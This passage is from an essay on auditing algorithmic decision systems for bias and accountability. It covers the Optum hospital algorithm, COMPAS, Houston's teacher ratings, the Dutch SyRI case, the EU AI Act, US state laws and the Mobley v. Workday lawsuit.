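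*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm must shut people out. If firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate from the same ranking, someone the first firm passes over can still get a job at a later one. This holds when firms go down the list until they fill their vacancies. It applies less well to pymetrics, whose models rejected anyone who scored below 0.5, however many other candidates had already found jobs.

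### Comparing mistakes

Selection rates do not show whether decisions were right. An auditor who knows the right answers can compare error rates instead, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for face-classification products in Gender Shades. This comparison can detect a system that selects equal shares of two groups but chooses well in one and almost at random in the other.

Auditors often lack the right answers to check a system's decisions against. An employer learns how well the people it hires do the job, but not how the people it rejected would have done. Sometimes the recorded answer is itself biased. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have violated parole. If a system reproduced those decisions for every group, an audit that compared it with the police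 records would find no errors.

### When a system predicts the wrong thing

The best-known audit of what a system predicts concerns a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3% for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It also asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

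The algorithm would have passed several common checks. It did not use race. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic selections, so a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that white patients were disadvantaged. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs later averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

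The algorithm predicted cost, but the programme was supposed to help people with the greatest health needs. The researchers compared the scores with patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so even an accurate prediction of cost would understate their needs. The researchers suggest that poverty, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes all contributed to the gap in care.

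To estimate the effect of this bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real algorithm would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted chronic conditions and 14.1% when it predicted cost. Changing the target still almost doubled the Black share, but the simulation's figure of 46.5% is better read as a measure of the bias than as a forecast of a repaired algorithm's results.

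The researchers contacted the developer only after completing their analysis. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified the developer as Optum. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the company without pay and hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

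Optum also called the study's conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. The hospital's records weaken this defence. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias.

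### What a disparity does not prove

Finding a disparity does not establish its cause. Kusner and Loftus explain that very different causes can produce the same data. For example, a country may grant fewer visas to members of one religion because officials are prejudiced against the religion, or because its members tend to do kinds of work that the visa rules disfavour. An auditor needs experiments or knowledge from outside the data to tell which explanation is right.

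An auditor can compare people with the same relevant qualifications and check whether a gap between groups remains. Ferrara developed a statistical test of this kind for rankings whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. Someone still has to decide which qualifications are relevant, and a measure that sounds legitimate can reflect discrimination, as in Kim's example of leadership ratings from biased managers. A model can also discriminate when its overall results are equal. Ferrara notes that it can favour a group on one characteristic and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals.

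A disparity also does not show that people would make fairer decisions without the software. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare an algorithm with human decisions. His team's unpublished analyses in public health, criminal justice and education found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. The comparison matters most when an organisation is choosing between the two. Being less biased than people does not excuse a bias that the developer could repair, as Optum's experiment suggested it could.

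In a US disparate-impact case, showing that a particular employment practice causes a disparity is only the first of three steps. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* explains that the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can respond by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Bommasani and colleagues had evidence only on the first step. They did not know how well the games predicted performance at work, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule are also in doubt, because the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional.

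### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with complete data, auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system because they define fairness differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. Loftus and colleagues recount that ProPublica accused the tool of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same prediction were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

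Both claims can be true. Researchers have since proved that a tool cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups, unless it makes no mistakes or the groups reoffend at the same rate. An invented example shows why. A tool labels people as high or low risk, and each group has 100 members.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
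| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Low-risk people who do not reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Harmless people labelled high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The tool is calibrated, because each label is right 80% of the time in both groups. Yet a harmless person in group A is more than three times as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in group B. This happens because more people in group A reoffend. To keep its labels equally reliable, the tool has to label more people in group A high risk, including more who are harmless.

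Equal selection rates, another standard, would require the tool to give the high-risk label to the same share of each group. It could do this by labeling additional people in group B, most of whom would not reoffend, or by clearing people in group A who are likely to reoffend. Either change would make its labels less reliable for one group than for the other.

Auditors therefore have to choose a measure based on what the decision does to people. If a high-risk label keeps someone in prison, the harmless people who receive it suffer most, which is a reason to compare how often harmless people in each group are labeled high-risk. If a high score brings extra medical care, it makes more sense to check whether equally sick people get the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

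## How could an audit make an organisation answer to the people it affects?

An employer can read an audit showing that its hiring tool disadvantages Black applicants and carry on using the tool. The accountability argument for audits is that organisations with power over people should have to justify how they use that power.

### What accountability requires

Several writers on algorithms take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

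The consequences can be informal. In many countries ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, yet they can be very effective at getting people redress, and bad publicity can end an official's career. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the organisation is only giving out information.

An audit supplies only part of accountability. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how a hospital's algorithm ranked Black patients. To hold the hospital accountable, a forum would also have had to ask why it selected patients by predicted cost, judge the answer, and be able to act if the answer was not good enough. Government audit offices have the same limitation. Bovens notes that they can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister. Auditors of hiring tools seldom report to a body with similar power.

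*Can AI be Accountable?* compares this account with a seven-stage model of auditing, which other researchers based on expert interviews and a review of 435 audit tools. The stages for gathering and analysing information fit the account well. But the model has no explicit stage for the forum and the organisation to discuss the findings, or for anyone to change the system. The paper counts publicising the results as the sanction, which seems generous, because publicity hurts only an organisation that has something to lose from it.

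Publishing a report can have some effect even when few readers act on it. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents used them to complain or switch schools, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

Some organisations deny that they owe anyone an explanation. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) imagines residents who ask a manufacturer what chemicals it releases into their water. The company replies that the law does not require it to tell them. If accountability existed only where both sides accepted the obligation, anyone could escape it by refusing. Johnson therefore treats such demands as a possible start of accountability, since they can lead to new customs or laws. Like the residents, outside auditors often have no right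 to an answer, but their evidence can make a refusal harder to defend.

### The due-process argument

The US Constitution forbids the state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process. This generally means that a government agency taking something away from people must tell them what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to contest it before an impartial decision-maker. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automation was making these rights much less useful.

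In *Technological Due Process*, Citron describes a programming error in Colorado's benefits software that imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, although federal and state law did not allow such limits. The software kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision), so a patient who lost her cover could not find out what had gone wrong. If she obtained a hearing, the officer might assume the computer was right, a tendency known as automation bias.

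An expert could have traced the error, but courts were unlikely to require an agency to pay for one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against what is at stake for the individual and how many mistakes the safeguard would prevent. Citron objects that judges who look at a single case count all of the expert's cost but only a small part of the benefit. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find an error that has cost 1,000 patients $5,000 each. The expert costs $50 per patient, but a judge looking at one patient's case would compare the full $50,000 with a $5,000 loss. Once programmers have corrected the software, later claimants also benefit at almost no extra cost.

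The same reasoning supports audits, because one thorough examination can help everyone the system assesses, without anyone first having to lose their benefits and bring a case. Citron wants agencies to improve hearings and to test their software before launch and whenever the policy changes, using invented cases written by independent policy experts. Citron and Pasquale (2014) similarly argue in *The Scored Society* that regulators should test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should be able to challenge decisions based on scores that misjudge them.

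### Two systems that nobody outside could check

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. A further calculation divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and placed each teacher in one of five bands. A teacher who scored −1.99 was "below" expectations and one who scored −2.01 was "well below", although an expert witness for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between the two scores. The district aimed to keep at most 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

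SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to. Teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and neither could their expert, who had much more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

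The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In May 2017 the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), allowed their due-process claim to proceed. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, and an appeals court had ruled that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The judge did not think SAS should have to reveal its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public agency bases such important decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy.

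He dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to identify good teaching. The Constitution sets a low standard for rationality and allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers therefore won only on their claim that they could not check the calculation.

The ruling was not a final verdict, and the case never went to trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled that October, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, says the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

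An audit would have strengthened the district's case. The judge observed that most states have procedures to check the quality of drug testing, but that none existed for teacher ratings. However, the air traffic controllers had won the right to test the evidence themselves, so an assurance from the district's own auditor would probably not have been enough for a teacher facing dismissal.

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. Nobody told them they had been flagged, though they could ask. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

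The court accepted that fighting fraud could justify linking people's data, but it found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government kept the risk indicators and the model secret. It said inspectors had validated the model, but the judges could not confirm this. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background. Without information about the model, the judges could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

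They also objected that no independent body reviewed each project in advance. The participating agencies judged for themselves which data they needed, and the committee that advised on projects consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The court refused to order the government to disclose the model, but said that the law would need further safeguards if the model stayed secret. An independent audit with full access might be one, although the court did not say what would suffice.

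Neither court had to decide whether any particular score or flag was wrong. This helps people who cannot prove an error because the evidence is secret, but the rulings do not show whether the system scored or flagged them correctly.

### From a group's results to one person's case

Audits of discrimination have the same limitation, because they describe groups. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a job, and a tool advances 350 of the Black applicants and 500 of the white ones. If Black applicants had advanced at the same rate as white applicants, 150 more of them would have got through. Even if bias explains that whole gap, it accounts for a net 23% of the 650 rejections of Black applicants, and the auditor cannot tell which ones. A good result doesn't show that an individual was treated correctly either, because a tool can select equal shares of every group and still assess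 one person's application wrongly.

The problem is smaller when a fault affects almost everyone. Income averaging could not lawfully establish any of the Robodebt debts that relied on it, so the government could cancel them all without examining each person's earnings. In Michigan, the 93% error rate would have justified treating every automatic fraud finding as wrong until the agency proved otherwise. A disparity in hiring seldom supports such a strong presumption.

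An audit can help a particular person only if she knows that a system assessed her, and which one. New York City requires employers to notify applicants about some hiring tools. By contrast, Citron found that benefits systems in California and Texas had cut people off without warning.

A rejected applicant also needs a report that she can understand and that covers her case. She would need to know which version of the tool the auditor tested, for which jobs and during what period. Houston gave teachers a general description of the method and instructions for reading their results, but neither helped them check a score.

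Someone with the power to change the decision also has to review her case. Citron proposes warning hearing officers about automation bias and making them explain how much they relied on the computer. An audit can help the reviewer by identifying the mistakes the system tends to make. The organisation must also be able to correct one record without recalculating everyone else's, which Houston said it could not do.

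If the organisation refuses a review, the affected person may need to sue, which requires standing, a legal right to bring the case. The Houston teachers had contracts that gave them a protected interest in their jobs, and a realistic threat of losing those jobs was enough for them to seek a court order. A job applicant has no contract to protect, and constitutional due process restricts the government, not private employers, so she would have to rely on another law, such as the ban on employment discrimination.

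The SyRI case shows how secrecy can make it harder to establish standing to sue. Two private citizens joined the lawsuit, but the court rejected their claims because they had not shown any concrete connection between themselves and the data in SyRI. It also rejected a national council representing benefit recipients, because the council was not a legal entity that could sue. The case succeeded because campaign groups could bring it in the general interest. An audit report that named the districts and dates of each project might have helped residents show that the system had probably processed their data.

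### What each forum can compel

The possible forums differ in what they can find out and what they can do about it.

| Forum | What it can compel | What it can do about a bad finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Records or access, if its legal powers allow | Fine the organisation or order changes | May lack the powers, staff or will |
| Court | Evidence held by the parties | Make binding orders and award compensation | Must wait for someone to sue |
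| Press | Nothing | Publish | Depends on leaks, tests and public interest |
| Customers | What they can negotiate in a contract | Take their business elsewhere | Often not the people the system judges |
| Affected groups | Nothing, unless a law gives them rights | Protest, campaign or sue | Often short of money and information |

A court has the strongest formal powers, but the Houston teachers did not get the software by going to court. When their lawyers asked for it, the district replied that it had no copy. The judge could still hold the district to account for relying on scores it could not check. Bovens calls the difficulty of working out who contributed what to a decision "the problem of many hands", and notes that courts often avoid it by holding the whole organisation responsible.

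Customers can punish a company by leaving, as Johnson points out in discussing boycotts. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of makers of networking equipment, who submit to compatibility tests because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. But a biased hiring tool may not inconvenience its customer, the employer. Houston's school district, a customer of SAS, could not see the code, but it dropped the contract in 2016, before the ruling.

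The weaker forums can be effective when they bring in a stronger one. For example, journalists' reporting helped lead to the parliamentary inquiry into Dutch childcare benefits.

### Letting affected people choose the questions

Whoever sets the scope of an audit decides what the organisation will have to explain. The auditors of pymetrics agreed to leave out results that combined race and sex, but Black women who had applied through pymetrics might well have asked for them.

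Citron suggests that agencies set up review boards through which the public could comment on a system's design and testing. Her precedent is Denver's Welfare Reform Board, whose members included welfare recipients, business representatives and service providers. That board dealt with welfare policy, not software, so it shows only that a city can set up such a body. Inviting people to submit unusual cases for the tests would be less demanding. Someone who works two part-time jobs while claiming benefits may think of a situation that a programmer would miss.

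The Houston lawsuit was not a formal audit, but it shows what can happen when affected people choose the questions. The teachers' union chose the system, hired the experts and decided what to challenge. Its members questioned more than the arithmetic, arguing that the scores were unstable and depended on the kind of class a person taught. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English were among those at risk of lower scores. But the union could not choose which findings the court could act on. The court did not settle whether these criticisms were right, because even if they were, the Constitution did not forbid the scores.

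Bovens therefore separates participation from accountability. People who are consulted contribute before an organisation makes a decision, but the organisation does not have to justify itself to them afterwards or face consequences. Consultation can improve the questions used in an audit, but someone must still be able to require the organisation to answer them.

It also takes time and money, which the people worst affected may not have. The Houston case lasted three years and had the support of a union with more than 6,100 members. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble getting one institution to accept valid records from another. To get a service, people collected the same evidence again or paid gatekeepers, and sometimes they still failed. Those who succeeded solved the problem only for themselves, and the next person still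 faced it. The study did not test participation in audits, and the problems it describes need not involve AI, but it suggests a danger in asking people to help repair institutions that have already taken their time and money. Some critics argue that audits entrench the power of the organisations they examine, and unpaid consultation could do the same.

Rahman and colleagues nevertheless propose an audit centred on citizens, which would follow a person's records from one institution to the next. Separate audits might find that each institution had followed its own rules, but miss the failure between them that the citizen experiences directly. An auditor could reduce the burden on participants by paying them and asking about their experiences rather than for technical advice. Unions and advice centres could also speak for their members or clients, as the union did in Houston. Rejected job applicants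 seldom have such an organisation and don't know one another, so an auditor would have to find them.

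## What do laws want audits to achieve?

Rejected job applicants can rarely pay for an audit, so they depend on what the law requires of employers and software companies. Legislators use audits in three ways. They can require organisations to have an audit. They can accept an assessment as evidence that an organisation has met another duty, such as selling only safe products. Or they can let a court consider an audit or a test when somebody sues, as part of the organisation's defence or as a reason for leniency.

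Local Law 144 and the EU's rules for large online platforms require audits, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will soon require them for the largest AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them, as evidence that the systems meet a set of requirements. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 (SB 5) does not require employers to test their hiring software, but a court may consider whether they did.

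| Law | Role of the audit or test | Purpose | Who carries it out | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois safety act | A duty in itself | To check that developers follow rules on catastrophic risks | An independent third party | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Evidence that a system meets the Act's requirements | To protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to help trade | Usually the company that sells the system | 2 December 2027 for hiring and benefits systems |
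| Connecticut's SB 5 | Evidence in a discrimination case | To prevent employment discrimination | Anyone the employer chooses | 1 October 2026 |

### Illinois and the move towards safety

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois safety act on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI) to publish how they plan to mitigate "catastrophic risks". Illinois legislators largely modelled it on laws in California and New York. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

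Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, this duty applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

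Safety auditors will have to judge whether a developer follows its own plans and the law's procedures, because they cannot count catastrophes that have not happened. Bias auditors have outcomes to measure, such as how many people from each group a hiring tool has advanced. The people at risk also have less recourse than rejected job applicants, who can sue under discrimination law. An Illinois resident who doubts a developer's safety audit can only ask the Attorney General to act.

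Pritzker presented the law as a response to a federal government "unwilling to step in", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California has since passed two laws to organise and register outside auditors.

### Why most EU assessments are self-assessments

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before selling the system, it must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that it has met them. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself:

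1. It checks that its quality management, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring systems, satisfies the Act.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with the Act's requirements.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

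The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only listed use in which outside assessors currently have a role. Providers of these systems can still assess themselves if they have fully followed the official standards. Separate rules apply to AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

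The preamble to the original Act explains why legislators limited outside assessment at first. Professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but hiring or benefits software creates different risks. Legislators gave the European Commission the power to extend outside assessment later. They also followed the EU's usual approach to product safety, in which manufacturers certify most goods themselves and national authorities check some afterwards.

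This kind of self-assessment may not be an audit, because the AI Act does not require the people who check the system to be separate from those who built it. But it does leave the kind of record that the judges in the SyRI case lacked. A provider could be fined if the declaration was wrong, and would have to give the authorities its documentation on request, though rejected applicants have no similar right to it.

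The amending regulation restates that the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Conformity assessments therefore exist partly to enable trade, since a provider that completes one can sell the same system in every member state.

### What the bias standard would decide

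The Act's requirements are broad. A provider must examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. European standards bodies are writing the details, and providers have an incentive to follow them. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for a related standard on quality management, products that conform to a standard "benefit from a presumption of conformity" with the law once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. A provider can use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough.

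DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body, describes prEN 18283, a standard on bias published as a draft in November 2026. The standard would set out how providers should assess and treat bias in their data and in design choices such as the type of algorithm. In practice, it would determine what providers check for in most self-assessments.

The draft standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" (the deployer is the organisation that uses the system). This wording could leave out bias that comes from the specification itself, as it did in Optum's hospital algorithm. However, the draft also refers to the context of the AI Act, whose rules on discrimination apply regardless of what the provider wanted, so the standard does not necessarily have this gap.

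The standard also has to deal with conflicting measures of fairness. Prescribing one measure would mean that engineers on a committee make a moral choice for hundreds of millions of people, but leaving the choice to providers would let each pick a measure that its system passes. *Standardised bias?* (2025) questions whether standards bodies have the ability or legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights.

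People affected by the standard may have little time to influence it. To speed up their work on AI, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge, decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. They would then address comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary, and kept the consultation open to everyone with an interest. But if they use the procedure for the bias standard, the first version could be published unchanged even if a union or civil rights group raises a valid objection.

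### The new European dates

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and said the burden on companies had been heavier than expected.

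A provider that lawfully sold a type of system before the relevant date can keep selling that type afterwards without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that nobody has ever assessed under the Act. The rule may also discourage providers from fixing old systems, because a provider that redesigns one to remove a bias could become subject to the full requirements.

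Permission to test for bias has taken effect before the duty to do so. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which auditors need to compare groups. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where processing the data is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. One example in the regulation is software that scores applications for public permits.

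### Anti-bias testing as evidence in American states

Under Connecticut's SB 5, employers cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the decision. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the provision took effect on 1 October 2026. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that a court or the state's human rights commission may also consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. The law does not guarantee that an employer with good test results will win the case.

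From October 2027, Connecticut employers will also have to tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill would have required employers to give written notice of the right to opt out of having personal data processed, and to state the main reasons for a decision against someone, but legislators dropped both requirements.

California has a similar rule on evidence. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, make both anti-bias testing and the lack of it relevant to a discrimination claim. The test's quality, recency and scope also matter, as do its results and the employer's response. An employer that found a serious disparity and did nothing would probably be in a worse position than if it had never tested.

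Illinois has chosen a different approach for employment. Since January 2026 its human rights law has banned AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, as well as the use of zip codes as a substitute for a protected trait. Employers must also notify employees about the use of AI. The state's draft rules would require these notices to name the tool, the decisions it affects and the jobs it covers. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) observes that the draft rules favour notice over compulsory bias audits. The state postponed work on the rules in June 2026, so employers must give notice without final instructions on how to do it.

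Colorado's 2024 AI law offered companies a stronger incentive. As first passed, it required them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected a violation through its own testing or review, if it also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. In 2025, before the law took effect, legislators postponed it to allow time for revisions. The original text shows how an audit defence could work, but it is not a reliable guide to companies' current duties.

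### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Bias audits in the United States mostly measure disparate impact, so they lose some of their legal value if nobody enforces the law against it. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of algorithms has been deleted. The Justice Department has since rejected the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

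The order changes enforcement less than it seems to. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI before the order. It had filed a brief supporting a rejected applicant, though. Private plaintiffs have now lost that kind of help, and employers no longer have an official explanation of what to test.

The president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and individuals can still sue under it. They can also bring claims under federal laws on age and disability, although courts disagree about whether job applicants can use disparate impact in age cases. The order does not affect state laws in Illinois, California and elsewhere.

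An employer therefore still has reason to look for disparities. It has less to fear from a federal investigation than before, but just as much from applicants, who may sue in large groups. It also has to be careful how it responds to a disparity. If it simply raises the scores of one racial group, rejected applicants from another group could sue for disparate treatment, and federal agencies still enforce the ban on that.

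### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes four other plaintiffs over forty who joined him. They allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

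Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024 and accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* explains that she found the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a single policy affecting them all, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She relied at this stage on the allegations in the complaint, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that she rejected Workday's request for a stricter standard of evidence.

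Workday then argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Workday cited two federal appeals courts that had reached that conclusion. Lin ruled that applicants could bring such claims. On 22 June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly broke the law from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software can reject people because of signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

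In the latest ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. Each employer decides which features to turn on and how to configure them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

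An auditor with full records could test these arguments. The auditor could see whom the software had scored, and compare rejection rates for older applicants at employers that used a feature with those at employers that did not. But the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, and their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Three years into the case, neither side has produced rejection rates by age, which a bias audit would start with.

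Workday told reporters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. In June, however, a judge ruled that the company did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because it was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between a company and its lawyers confidential. This privilege can encourage a company to look for problems it would otherwise prefer not to know about, but it also prevents the plaintiffs from checking Workday's public assurance. Courts generally do not let a party rely on privileged evidence while keeping it secret, so an employer that wants its testing to count in its favor in Connecticut or California will probably have to disclose the results.

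### Ajunwa's case for a duty to audit

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, anticipated this lack of evidence in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021). She argues that automation makes discrimination in hiring easier to commit and harder to detect. Applicants who sue have to meet a high standard of proof but cannot inspect the software, which companies can use intellectual property law to keep secret.

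Ajunwa's solution starts with a proposal by other legal scholars that employers have a duty of care to avoid discrimination, in addition to their duty not to discriminate deliberately. An employer cannot take proper care over a hiring system without knowing how it affects applicants, so she concludes that the duty of care implies a duty to audit. She wants both internal and external audits, and would require employers to keep records of applications. She cites workplace safety inspections and the financial audits that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires as precedents. Employers that pass an external audit could display a certification mark, which might help them attract applicants.

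The argument depends on employers having a duty of care. Courts have generally treated Title VII as a ban on discrimination, and have not required employers to take particular precautions against it. A legislature would probably have to create the duty, as New York City did for certain tools. But *Mobley* supports Ajunwa's account of the problem, which does not depend on this legal theory.

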